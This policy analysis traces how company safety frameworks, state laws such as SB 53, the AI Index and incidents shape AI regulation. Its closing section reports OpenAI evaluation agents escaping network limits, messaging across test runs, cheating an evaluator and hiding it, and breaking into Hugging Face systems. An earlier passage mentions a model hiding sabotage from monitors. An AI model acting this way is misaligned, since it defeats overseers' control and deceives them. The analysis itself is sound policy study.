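A demand for more evidence can be sincere, or it can be a way to prevent action. Bommasani and colleagues illustrated the second case with the history of tobacco. By the 1950s, researchers had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Cigarette companies had confirmed the harm in their own research, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "Doubt is our product". The companies also supported research organisations that would call for more studies.

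An official report broke the deadlock over smoking regulation. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, and two years later companies had to print a warning on cigarette packets. They had lobbied to keep it to a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", whereas a proposed law in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones. As with SB 53, a respected report made some kind of law hard to avoid, and the affected industry then concentrated on making the law milder.

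The working group said it was not accusing AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies. Some commenters on the draft still thought the comparison was unfair, because AI developers publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Tobacco companies did hide what they knew, whereas much of the California report's evidence on biological weapons came from AI companies' own publications.

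Acting without evidence can also go wrong. A rule based on a poor measurement may burden the wrong companies for years, and the group's chapter on thresholds is largely about that danger. So a legislator cannot assume that everyone who asks for more research is stalling.

One fairly good test of a call for more evidence is whether the people making it support measures that would produce it. Newsom passes, since he commissioned an analysis, published it and signed a law within a year. The trade associations' record is mixed. They said they shared the goal of safe development, but they objected to giving the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, calling it unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might get hold of the information. The security concern is reasonable, and the law addresses it by restricting who can see the summaries. It is harder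 to accept that a state should wait for better evidence of risk and also go without the summaries, which would provide some.

Even sincere requests take time. A year passed between the veto and the signature, and according to the group, the models became considerably more dangerous during that year. The state got a law that more people would accept but that required much less.

### Laws that borrow from other laws

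Legislators also learn from each other, which makes any one report's influence harder to isolate. The committee's July analysis cites both New York's RAISE Act and the working group as reasons to add audits. It also contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days, and that comparison led to the rule on reporting imminent dangers within 24 hours. New York's bill also had much higher penalties, up to $30 million for repeat offences, which California did not copy.

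The committee staff named the EU's AI Act, along with SB 1047 and the working group's report, as an inspiration for how SB 53 decides which developers to cover. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, a threshold ten times lower than California's, but it also lets regulators consider other criteria. It also gives scientists a formal role, since an expert panel can alert regulators to a dangerous model that the threshold misses, without needing a legislator to write its findings into a bill.

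SB 53 has a weaker version of the same thing. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Its recommendations should reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted international standards. A future edition of the International AI Safety Report, or a brief from the UN scientific panel, could therefore help change whom the law covers even if no governor commissions anything. But the department can only advise. The legislature would still have to pass an amendment, and the same companies and trade associations would write to the same committee.

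## Do AI companies' own publications set the agenda?

American legislators have mostly asked AI companies for a document that some companies were already writing, so company publications have probably shaped the form of AI regulation more than any independent report has. Companies have been less successful at getting governments to adopt demanding proposals. In 2026 officials acted soon after several company announcements, but they tended to adopt the least demanding part of what the company had proposed, and other events could explain some of their decisions.

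### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published one of the first frontier safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea adapted from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards before moving up a level. OpenAI published a similar document in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

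Governments were involved from the beginning. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and several did. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that singled out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that most American state bills have used since.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a framework before the Paris summit, say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and hold back a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 20 signatories. The study suggests that the text was negotiated with the companies over weeks, which would explain why the commitments are one of the two lightest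 of the nine frameworks it compares. Nobody can enforce the pledge, but it turned the practice of a few companies into an expectation for all the leading ones.

### The law and the company policy, clause by clause

California's SB 53 was the first American law to require a published framework, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed its approach. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Its list of contents for the framework is nearly the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The table compares that list with Anthropic's policy of September 2023.

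| What the law requires | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for catastrophic risk | Safety levels, which depend on a model's dangerous capabilities |
| Mitigations | Specific safeguards for each level |
| Security for model weights | Protection against theft, stricter at higher levels |
| Internal governance | The board approves changes to the policy |
| Rules for deciding on release and internal use | Safeguards before release, and against misuse by insiders |
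| Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days | Changes published before they take effect, but no yearly review |
| A duty to follow the framework | A voluntary promise |
| Nothing | A pause in training if safeguards fall behind |

Nearly every clause in SB 53 has a counterpart in Anthropic's policy, which was two years old when Newsom signed the law. The important differences are in the last two rows. The state made the promise enforceable but left out the pause, Anthropic's most demanding commitment. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required companies to hold back high-risk models, but legislators removed the requirement.

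### Who copied whom?

CSIS calls the process coevolution, meaning that companies and governments developed their frameworks in parallel and borrowed from each other. The same few companies commented on every proposal, and many of the same academics and campaign groups worked on several of them. Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and then led a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bommasani helped write both the code and the California report. The overlap has continued. Ziosi wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is carrying out SB 53, with 12 co-authors, including Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, and Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

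On 7 July 2025 Anthropic published a proposed transparency law. Two days later Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53 to make the largest companies disclose their safety practices. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the governor's working group with the idea. Two days is very little time to rewrite a bill, so Anthropic's proposal probably did not prompt the change, unless the senator's staff had seen it early. A week later, however, the Assembly committee took its first revenue threshold from that proposal.

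SB 53 also departs from Anthropic's proposal, which did not require companies to protect their model weights. CSIS found that omission surprising. The working group had recommended disclosure about weight protection, and SB 53 requires it.

Legislators took the form of the document from companies, the computing threshold from Biden's order, and the case for compulsory disclosure from the California report. The report's case is hard to separate from the companies' influence, since advice to disclose safety practices makes most sense if companies have already written them down.

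Other legislators copied SB 53. CSIS suggests that the bill's final version had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it. The early company documents thus influenced laws whose drafters may never have read them. But legislators have since gone further than SB 53. Illinois requires independent audits, and the federal draft would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside verifier every six months. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, which could suspend much of SB 53.

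### Why the independent reports need the companies

Companies usually publish a system card with each major model, summarising the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they added. Some also publish longer risk reports. Companies hold most of the evidence on their newest models, so independent assessments have to rely heavily on these documents.

The bibliography of the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report gives a rough idea of how heavily it relies on AI companies' publications. An asterisk marks every reference that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors from such companies. Counting asterisks would still be a poor measure of dependence, because a company's paper on a general mathematical method would count as much as a system card containing the only public evidence on a dangerous capability. In the 2026 edition, dependence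 is probably greatest in the account of how companies manage risk, which could hardly exist without their frameworks, and in the evidence on weapons and deception. It is probably smallest on jobs, where economists have their own data.

This dependence affects the choice of subjects as well as the facts. Companies that fear biological misuse test for it, and independent experts can then assess the results. A risk that no company measures will look poorly evidenced, even if it is serious. The evidence also comes from few companies. A 2025 index cited by CSIS found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. The index was published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks.

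### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model, Mythos, could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. It gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. The Trump administration had spent more than a year trying to remove AI rules, but after the announcement it briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were "studying possibly an executive order" so that such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

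The order came out in early June and was much weaker than Hassett had suggested. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share models with the government before release, so that officials could assess national security and cybersecurity risks. In the same period, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, similar to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos or its sister model, Fable.

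Hassett's remarks are better evidence of influence than any summit declaration, because he spoke while the order was still under discussion and described a danger of the kind Anthropic had just reported. He did not mention the company's publications in the words CSIS quotes, and the model's abilities, not Anthropic's description of them, presumably alarmed the White House. But Anthropic decided when the public learned of those abilities. A company that kept quiet about a similar model would have given officials much less reason to act.

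Anthropic had less control over the response. The voluntary order suited it fairly well, since it was already letting the government test its models. It seems less likely that the company wanted the export directive, which cut off every foreign customer.

CSIS argues that withholding Mythos was consistent with the pledges companies made at Seoul, but that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do it, and another developer might have released the model.

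### An essay and a White House accord

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for more than disclosure. In July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposes that companies admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with nearly the same access as employees; that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development; and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Other major developers backed the call within two days, but policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

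On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and an independent board that supervises safety. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

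The two documents share the idea of outside evaluators and appeared a short time apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claimed only that the accord had advocated steps similar to his own, which is fair. Officials did not credit him. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) quotes the president's adviser David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, who had signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

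The accord also leaves out the essay's main point, which is to slow down. Basu sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves. He also presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures at AI companies, which could have led to an accord without the essay. At most, the essay and the July letter had made outside evaluation a familiar idea by the time the White House needed something to announce.

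In September, the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, in connection with a state visit. Amodei applauded this in a footnote. The hotline fits his proposal too, but governments usually prepare such visits for months, so his essay is unlikely to have caused it.

### The leaked bill

Companies also try to influence legislation more directly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published by June 2026, Amodei compared politicians facing AI to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay and then turned the framework into a draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October.

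*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement on the draft's origins by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. According to Cimino, Anthropic had promoted its framework for months, federal policymakers wanted to see it "in bill form", and the company sent a text to a small number of congressional offices. Few other cases show so clearly how a company's publication reaches legislators. This route bypassed the independent reports, and the public learned of the draft only through a leak.

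The draft was mild. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). SB 53 and its successors use similar thresholds to define a catastrophe, but they do so to decide what companies must assess and report. Requiring an *imminent* risk sets a much higher bar, since officials would have to show that a disaster was close before they could act.

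Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz, an AI writer who often criticises Anthropic for not being cautious enough, objected to offering legislators such a text even as a starting point, because a first draft tends to anchor what follows. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

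### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

Six weeks after the leak, on 30 November, Amodei published his second essay on pacing. He proposed federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development at the frontier. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would start with a voluntary 14-day wait and had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

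Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), although he still thinks Anthropic's idea of responsible practice is "woefully inadequate".

Other reactions were cooler. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine *National Review*, said that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. They want companies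 to pause AI research as soon as possible, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The early responses came from commentators and investors, so it is too soon to say whether the essay will lead to official action. The timing is good, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and calls for new restrictions are growing. Senior Republicans, including Vice President Vance, have also noticed the companies' campaign. Vance described the companies as "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). If Congress passes a law requiring a waiting period before new models can help build their successors, the essay will be an obvious source to check, because the idea is unusual.

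### Do companies promote rules that suit them?

The leaked draft is the best evidence that AI companies' publications set the agenda. SB 53 also suggests this, since a company covered by the law must publish and follow its own framework but still decides what to put in it. The law could encourage weaker promises, because a company risks a penalty for breaking a specific commitment but not for committing to very little.

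The existing frameworks were not especially good. CSIS cites a SaferAI rating of companies' risk management in which the best company scored 34% and every company's practices ranked as weak or very weak. A separate tracker of how well companies keep their Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. Legislators copied the format of these frameworks without requiring companies to improve them.

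Companies' interests also differ, which limits how far any of them can write the rules alone. The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* that the companies disagreed over a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Such disagreement gives legislators more freedom than they would have if every company gave the same advice.

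### When an admission counts against the company

Defenders of company publications reply that a company has no reason to invent bad news about its own product. Courts similarly give extra weight to statements that hurt the person who made them. On this view, Anthropic's report on Mythos deserves more trust than an outsider's warning would, because the company gave up sales by acting on it.

AI companies' specific, damaging admissions about themselves are much more credible than their general warnings about the future. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, and also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies can be sued for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus, so the warning protected Anthropic. Such warnings also make the technology sound more powerful, as Bender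 and her co-writers complained about the 2023 pause letter.

It is unclear whether even the training delay went against Anthropic's interests. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or they may think a reputation for caution is worth more than six weeks. Amodei argues in his essay that responsible behaviour helps Anthropic to recruit, and that rivals copy it for that reason. If he is right, such steps are partly in the company's interest and so provide less independent evidence of danger, even if they are sincere.

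Selective omission by AI companies is a bigger problem than exaggeration. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Legislators would not have learned this from a system card, and no independent panel could have cited it. Embedded evaluators would help if they could publish their findings without the company's permission. Anthropic has begun working with some, but it can still end the arrangement at any time.

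## How far do the AI Index and the State of AI Report reach policymakers?

Politicians quote the AI Index, usually for a single figure comparing their country with others. There is much less evidence that they use the State of AI Report. Both publications survey the whole field every year and neither has a government sponsor, so the difference probably comes from the kind of evidence they contain and who publishes them.

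### How Stanford compiles the AI Index

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the Index each spring, with the help of donations. A steering committee of academics and people from industry, led by the computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, oversees it. A small staff assembles the numbers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) takes many of its numbers from outside organisations, including the research group Epoch AI, LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey and Lightcast, which analyses job advertisements. The report has nine chapters and nearly 400 pages. Stanford also publishes the raw data and an online tool that compares the AI "vibrancy" of 36 countries.

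In the 2026 AI Index, the co-chairs' main conclusion was that AI is growing faster than the systems around it can adapt. About 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet spread. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. American private investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's. Documented AI incidents rose to 362, from 233 the year before. Nearly all leading developers publish their models' scores on capability tests, but their reporting on safety and fairness is patchy.

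### How Benaich makes the State of AI Report

Benaich has published the State of AI Report since 2018 and edits it himself, according to Air Street Capital's *About the State of AI*. Air Street Capital, his venture capital firm, invests in AI companies. His operation is much smaller than Stanford's. For the 2026 edition, the firm offered a researcher up to $3,000 for about 30 days' work, including building charts, checking facts and coordinating peer review.

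*State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is a set of slides with a good deal of commentary, and it describes a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Benaich contrasts the roughly $733 billion that four American cloud companies plan to invest in 2026 with the EU's initial €1 billion for its AI "gigafactories", though he warns that the two figures measure different things. He gives safety a fair amount of space for an investor. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hid sabotage better than earlier models when monitors could see only its written reasoning.

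He counts two of the ten predictions he made in 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. One of his nine new predictions is that an autonomous team of AI systems will beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power.

### Draghi's 40, 15 and 3

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on the EU's competitiveness in 2024. In a September 2025 speech, *One year after the Draghi report*, he complained that the EU had been too slow to act on it. His evidence on advanced AI was a count of the models each region had produced the year before, which a footnote credits to the AI Index. The original count is in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Draghi used the count again in Milan on 1 December, according to LaPresse's *Artificial intelligence, Draghi* (2025). The description of the count changed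 each time he used it.

| | United States | China | Europe | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2025 edition | 40 "notable AI models" | 15 | 3, for Europe | – |
| Draghi, September 2025 | 40 "large foundation models" | 15 | 3, for the EU | AI Index, 2024 edition |
| Draghi, December 2025 | 40 "major fundamental models" | 15 | 3, for the EU | None in LaPresse's account |

A notable model isn't necessarily large, and Europe includes countries outside the EU. The footnote also cites the wrong edition, since the 2024 one came out in April of that year, too early to count all of that year's models. The December wording may be partly due to translation. These slips don't change Draghi's point much, but they show how quickly a figure's definition gets lost when others cite it.

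A bigger problem is that the number of models a country produces is a poor guide to who is ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), a summary of the same edition, also reports that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones on major tests, although China had produced far fewer.

Draghi went on to ask for a radical simplification of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and for a pause before the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems took effect. A count of models can show that Europe is behind but not why, so he needed other research to support blaming regulation. One such study estimated that the GDPR had raised European firms' data costs by about 20% compared with their American peers.

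### What officials take from the Index

When Governor Newsom's office announced that he had signed SB 53, it used the Index to promote California's share of AI jobs. The state had 15.7% of all American AI job postings in 2024, ahead of Texas with 8.8% (Governor of California, 2025). Newsom's office probably knew what Stanford publishes on risk, since Fei-Fei Li, who co-led his working group, also co-directs the institute behind the Index. Legislators could read about the risks in the working group's own report.

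At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw objected when Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), placed India in a second group of AI economies. He said Stanford ranked India third in the world. Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* quotes him as including AI talent in that third place, whereas Firstpost's *India ranks among top global AI powers, says Ashwini Vaishnaw at Davos* (2026) puts India second for talent. Both articles also report that he used the word "preparedness". He was probably referring to Stanford's country tool, which measures something broader and vaguer than preparedness.

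The next month, India's Press Information Bureau cited the Index on the growth of AI hiring in India, about 33% a year, in a document on human capital, one of the New Delhi summit's themes. The host used the Index in its own material for the summit, but the summit's declaration never mentions the International AI Safety Report. Vaishnaw had written a foreword to that report, but he cited Stanford's ranking when someone questioned India's standing.

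These are only a few cases, and nobody has published a good count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page mentions hundreds of academic citations and references by senior policymakers in the United States, Britain and the EU, but gives no number for the policymakers' references. Databases such as Overton, which searches policy documents for the works they cite, could supply one. That count would probably credit Draghi's footnote to the wrong edition and miss Vaishnaw's reply, which was spoken and mentioned only "Stanford". It would also give a boast about job postings and a finding about safety testing equal weight as evidence of influence.

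### Why numbers and rankings travel

A speaker can quote "40, 15 and 3" without defending the method behind the figures. An argument is harder to borrow because it stops making sense without its premises. Stanford HAI makes the Index easier to quote by publishing *AI Index 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a short selection of findings for policymakers. The first finding is that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024.

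The reports' caveats rarely reach policymakers along with the figures. Stanford HAI warns that its investment figures probably understate China's spending because they leave out government funds. People who quote only the 23 to 1 ratio omit that warning.

Rankings also encourage people to think of AI as a race, since the obvious response to a ranking is to try to move up it. The count of 362 incidents isn't broken down by country, so no minister can be embarrassed by it or take credit for it. Stanford HAI's list of press mentions includes an Associated Press story from September 2026. Its headline refers to the world's debate about AI's risks, but the reporters cited the Index on China's rise as a rival to the United States.

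The Index did not create the idea of a race, though. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the record of a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, shows its limited role. The chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI "the space race of the 21st century". Neither he nor the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, mentioned the Index in his opening statement, although Anthropic's Jack Clark, a witness, sits on its steering committee. Another witness, Mark Beall, cited two think tanks' estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The committee studies competition with China and can get its numbers from many sources.

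Beall also tried to complicate the idea, telling the committee that there were two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". There is no league table for the second race, which he said gets less attention because it is harder to grasp.

### A single measure of capability

Some findings that bear on risk do spread, if researchers can reduce them to one number. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this in March 2025 with a chart of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and its later estimates show faster doubling.

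A very similar figure has since appeared in a written statement to the British Parliament. In *Artificial intelligence update*, dated 7 September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The figure came from the government's AI Security Institute, not from METR, but like METR's it gives a doubling time for task length. Narayan used it to argue that people's ability to understand, secure and control these systems must advance at the same pace.

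This figure loses its context as easily as Draghi's did. Narayan's sentence gives no starting length, so a reader can't tell whether the tasks grew from minutes to hours or from hours to days, and "reliably" does not specify a success rate. But doubling every five months is alarming even without these details, and it does not depend on which country built the model. A minister can quote it to explain why his government is acting on risk, which is hard to do with a ranking.

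### What an investor's name does to credibility

Benaich doesn't claim that governments use his State of AI Report, and Draghi, Newsom and Vaishnaw all quoted Stanford instead. One reason is that the report is mostly his own selection and commentary, so it has fewer neutral statistics for officials to use. The other is that he has money in the industry he describes, which leaves officials who cite him open to criticism for relying on someone with a financial stake.

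Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, wrote that the report "obviously comes with a lot of bias". His example was a survey of about 1,200 people, in which 95% said they used AI at work or home. People who answer an investor's survey of AI practitioners are hardly typical, so the figure is nearly useless as a measure of how many professionals use AI.

Disclosing conflicts of interest helps, but Benaich has done so unevenly. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a review of the 2025 edition, noted that he acknowledged conflicts without specifying them. When he introduced the 2026 edition, he named several companies he has invested in, including Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. He also argued that Europe should spend steadily on researchers, computing and energy for AI. Both companies are European and would probably benefit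 from more public money for the field, though the advice may still be good.

His scorecard counts in his favour, since few people who advise governments publish their mistakes. But he grades his own predictions, and he rated five of the ten "partly right", a category that leaves a lot to his judgement. For example, he gave himself partial credit for predicting a backlash against data centres because its effect on the November elections was still unknown.

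Stanford's AI Index has industry ties too. Besides Clark, its steering committee includes James Manyika of Google and Terah Lyons of JPMorgan Chase. These ties rarely come up when politicians cite the Index, because a university's name reassures people who cannot check the data themselves. Vaishnaw, for example, could cite its ranking without explaining who had compiled it or how.

### AI 2027, a story with one famous reader

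A report can reach a senior politician without an institution's name on it. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI might develop over the next few years, without a government mandate or university backing. *AI 2027* ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The critic Gary Marcus compared its style to that of a thriller (Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*).

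The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *The New York Times* in May 2025 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Later that month he interviewed Vice President Vance, who told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance did not give the title, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. No other senior politician seems to have said they read it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #117* (2025), adds that Ivanka Trump had read *Situational Awareness*, an essay by another former OpenAI employee.

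Kokotajlo's scenario got Vice President Vance's attention, which most reports never do, but he does not seem to have accepted it. The scenario has AI transforming the world within a few years. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and pointed out that there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. He was more worried about what technology does to dating and friendship.

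*Se Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI, and cites Vance's interview as an example. If so, they fitted the story into the race they already had in mind, as readers did with the Index's figures. At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on a bill to require that highly capable AI be aligned with human values, but he also presented China as the likely source of the danger.

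Kokotajlo's team published a sequel in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of safety work. This story will be much harder to read as a reason for the United States to go faster.

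## Do incidents move governments more than reports do?

After years of scenarios and laboratory tests, officials had a real incident to respond to in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Within ten weeks, a British minister had told Parliament about this and similar cases, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the UN Security Council had met to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Few reports, if any, have had such a quick response. But some of the measures that people might credit to the incident were already under way, and the governments that had opposed global rules on AI still opposed them.

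### What happened at Hugging Face

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives a short account of the events. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around limits on their network access and passed messages between test runs meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. According to Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

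OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 79*, OpenAI researchers told a security conference on 5 August that agents in different test environments had been leaving each other messages since May and helping each other finish the tests. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, and METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, investigated independently.

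Officials were reacting to a series of incidents, of which the one at Hugging Face was the best known. In the same months, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in an earlier incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' live systems during similar tests. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

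Nearly all the early information came from the companies involved, and ministers did not have to wait for an expert report to learn that something had gone wrong.

### What was already under way

An incident can easily get credit for decisions that people had been working on for months. The clearest example is the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Its text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's disclosure. One day is too short to draft a federal bill, and the same two members had released an earlier draft on 4 June. The incident may have drawn more attention to the bill, but it can't explain its contents.

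Frontier AI was also already on leaders' agendas. The G7 had invited the heads of AI companies to its summit at Évian in France, according to a Brookings briefing on the summer's meetings. On 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said that AI could be the security threat of the decade. *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that she urged governments not to wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting. She was in effect predicting that governments would respond sooner to a disaster than to a warning. The UN scientific panel had issued its own warning five days before she spoke.

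The dates rule out some of the causes that people might suggest.

| Date (2026) | What governments did | Could the incident have caused it? | Could the UN panel's September brief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan release a draft federal bill | No | No |
| 6 July | Cooper warns of an "AI Hiroshima" | No | No |
| 22 July | Date on the FRONTIER Act text | Not the contents | No |
| 7 September | British minister's statement to Parliament | Yes | No |
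| 20 September | US proposes an incident notification system to China | Plausibly | No |
| 23 September | Security Council meeting | Plausibly | Not the meeting, but perhaps some speeches |
| 30 November | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Plausibly | Possibly |

### The panel's first thematic brief

The UN panel published its brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure and less than four weeks after the company's fuller account. An annual report would have taken much longer. The brief came out as an advance unedited version so that leaders could have it during the General Assembly's high-level week in New York. The panel worked from the disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research.

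Its main conclusion is that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly as agents become more capable and better at hiding what they do. Bengio explained the reasoning in the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long thought that three conditions could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now occurred together in a real system.

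The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were lagging behind capabilities. Its "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. Better security will solve most of the problem if poor cybersecurity and lagging safeguards are enough to explain it. But if the panel's concern about training is right, safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

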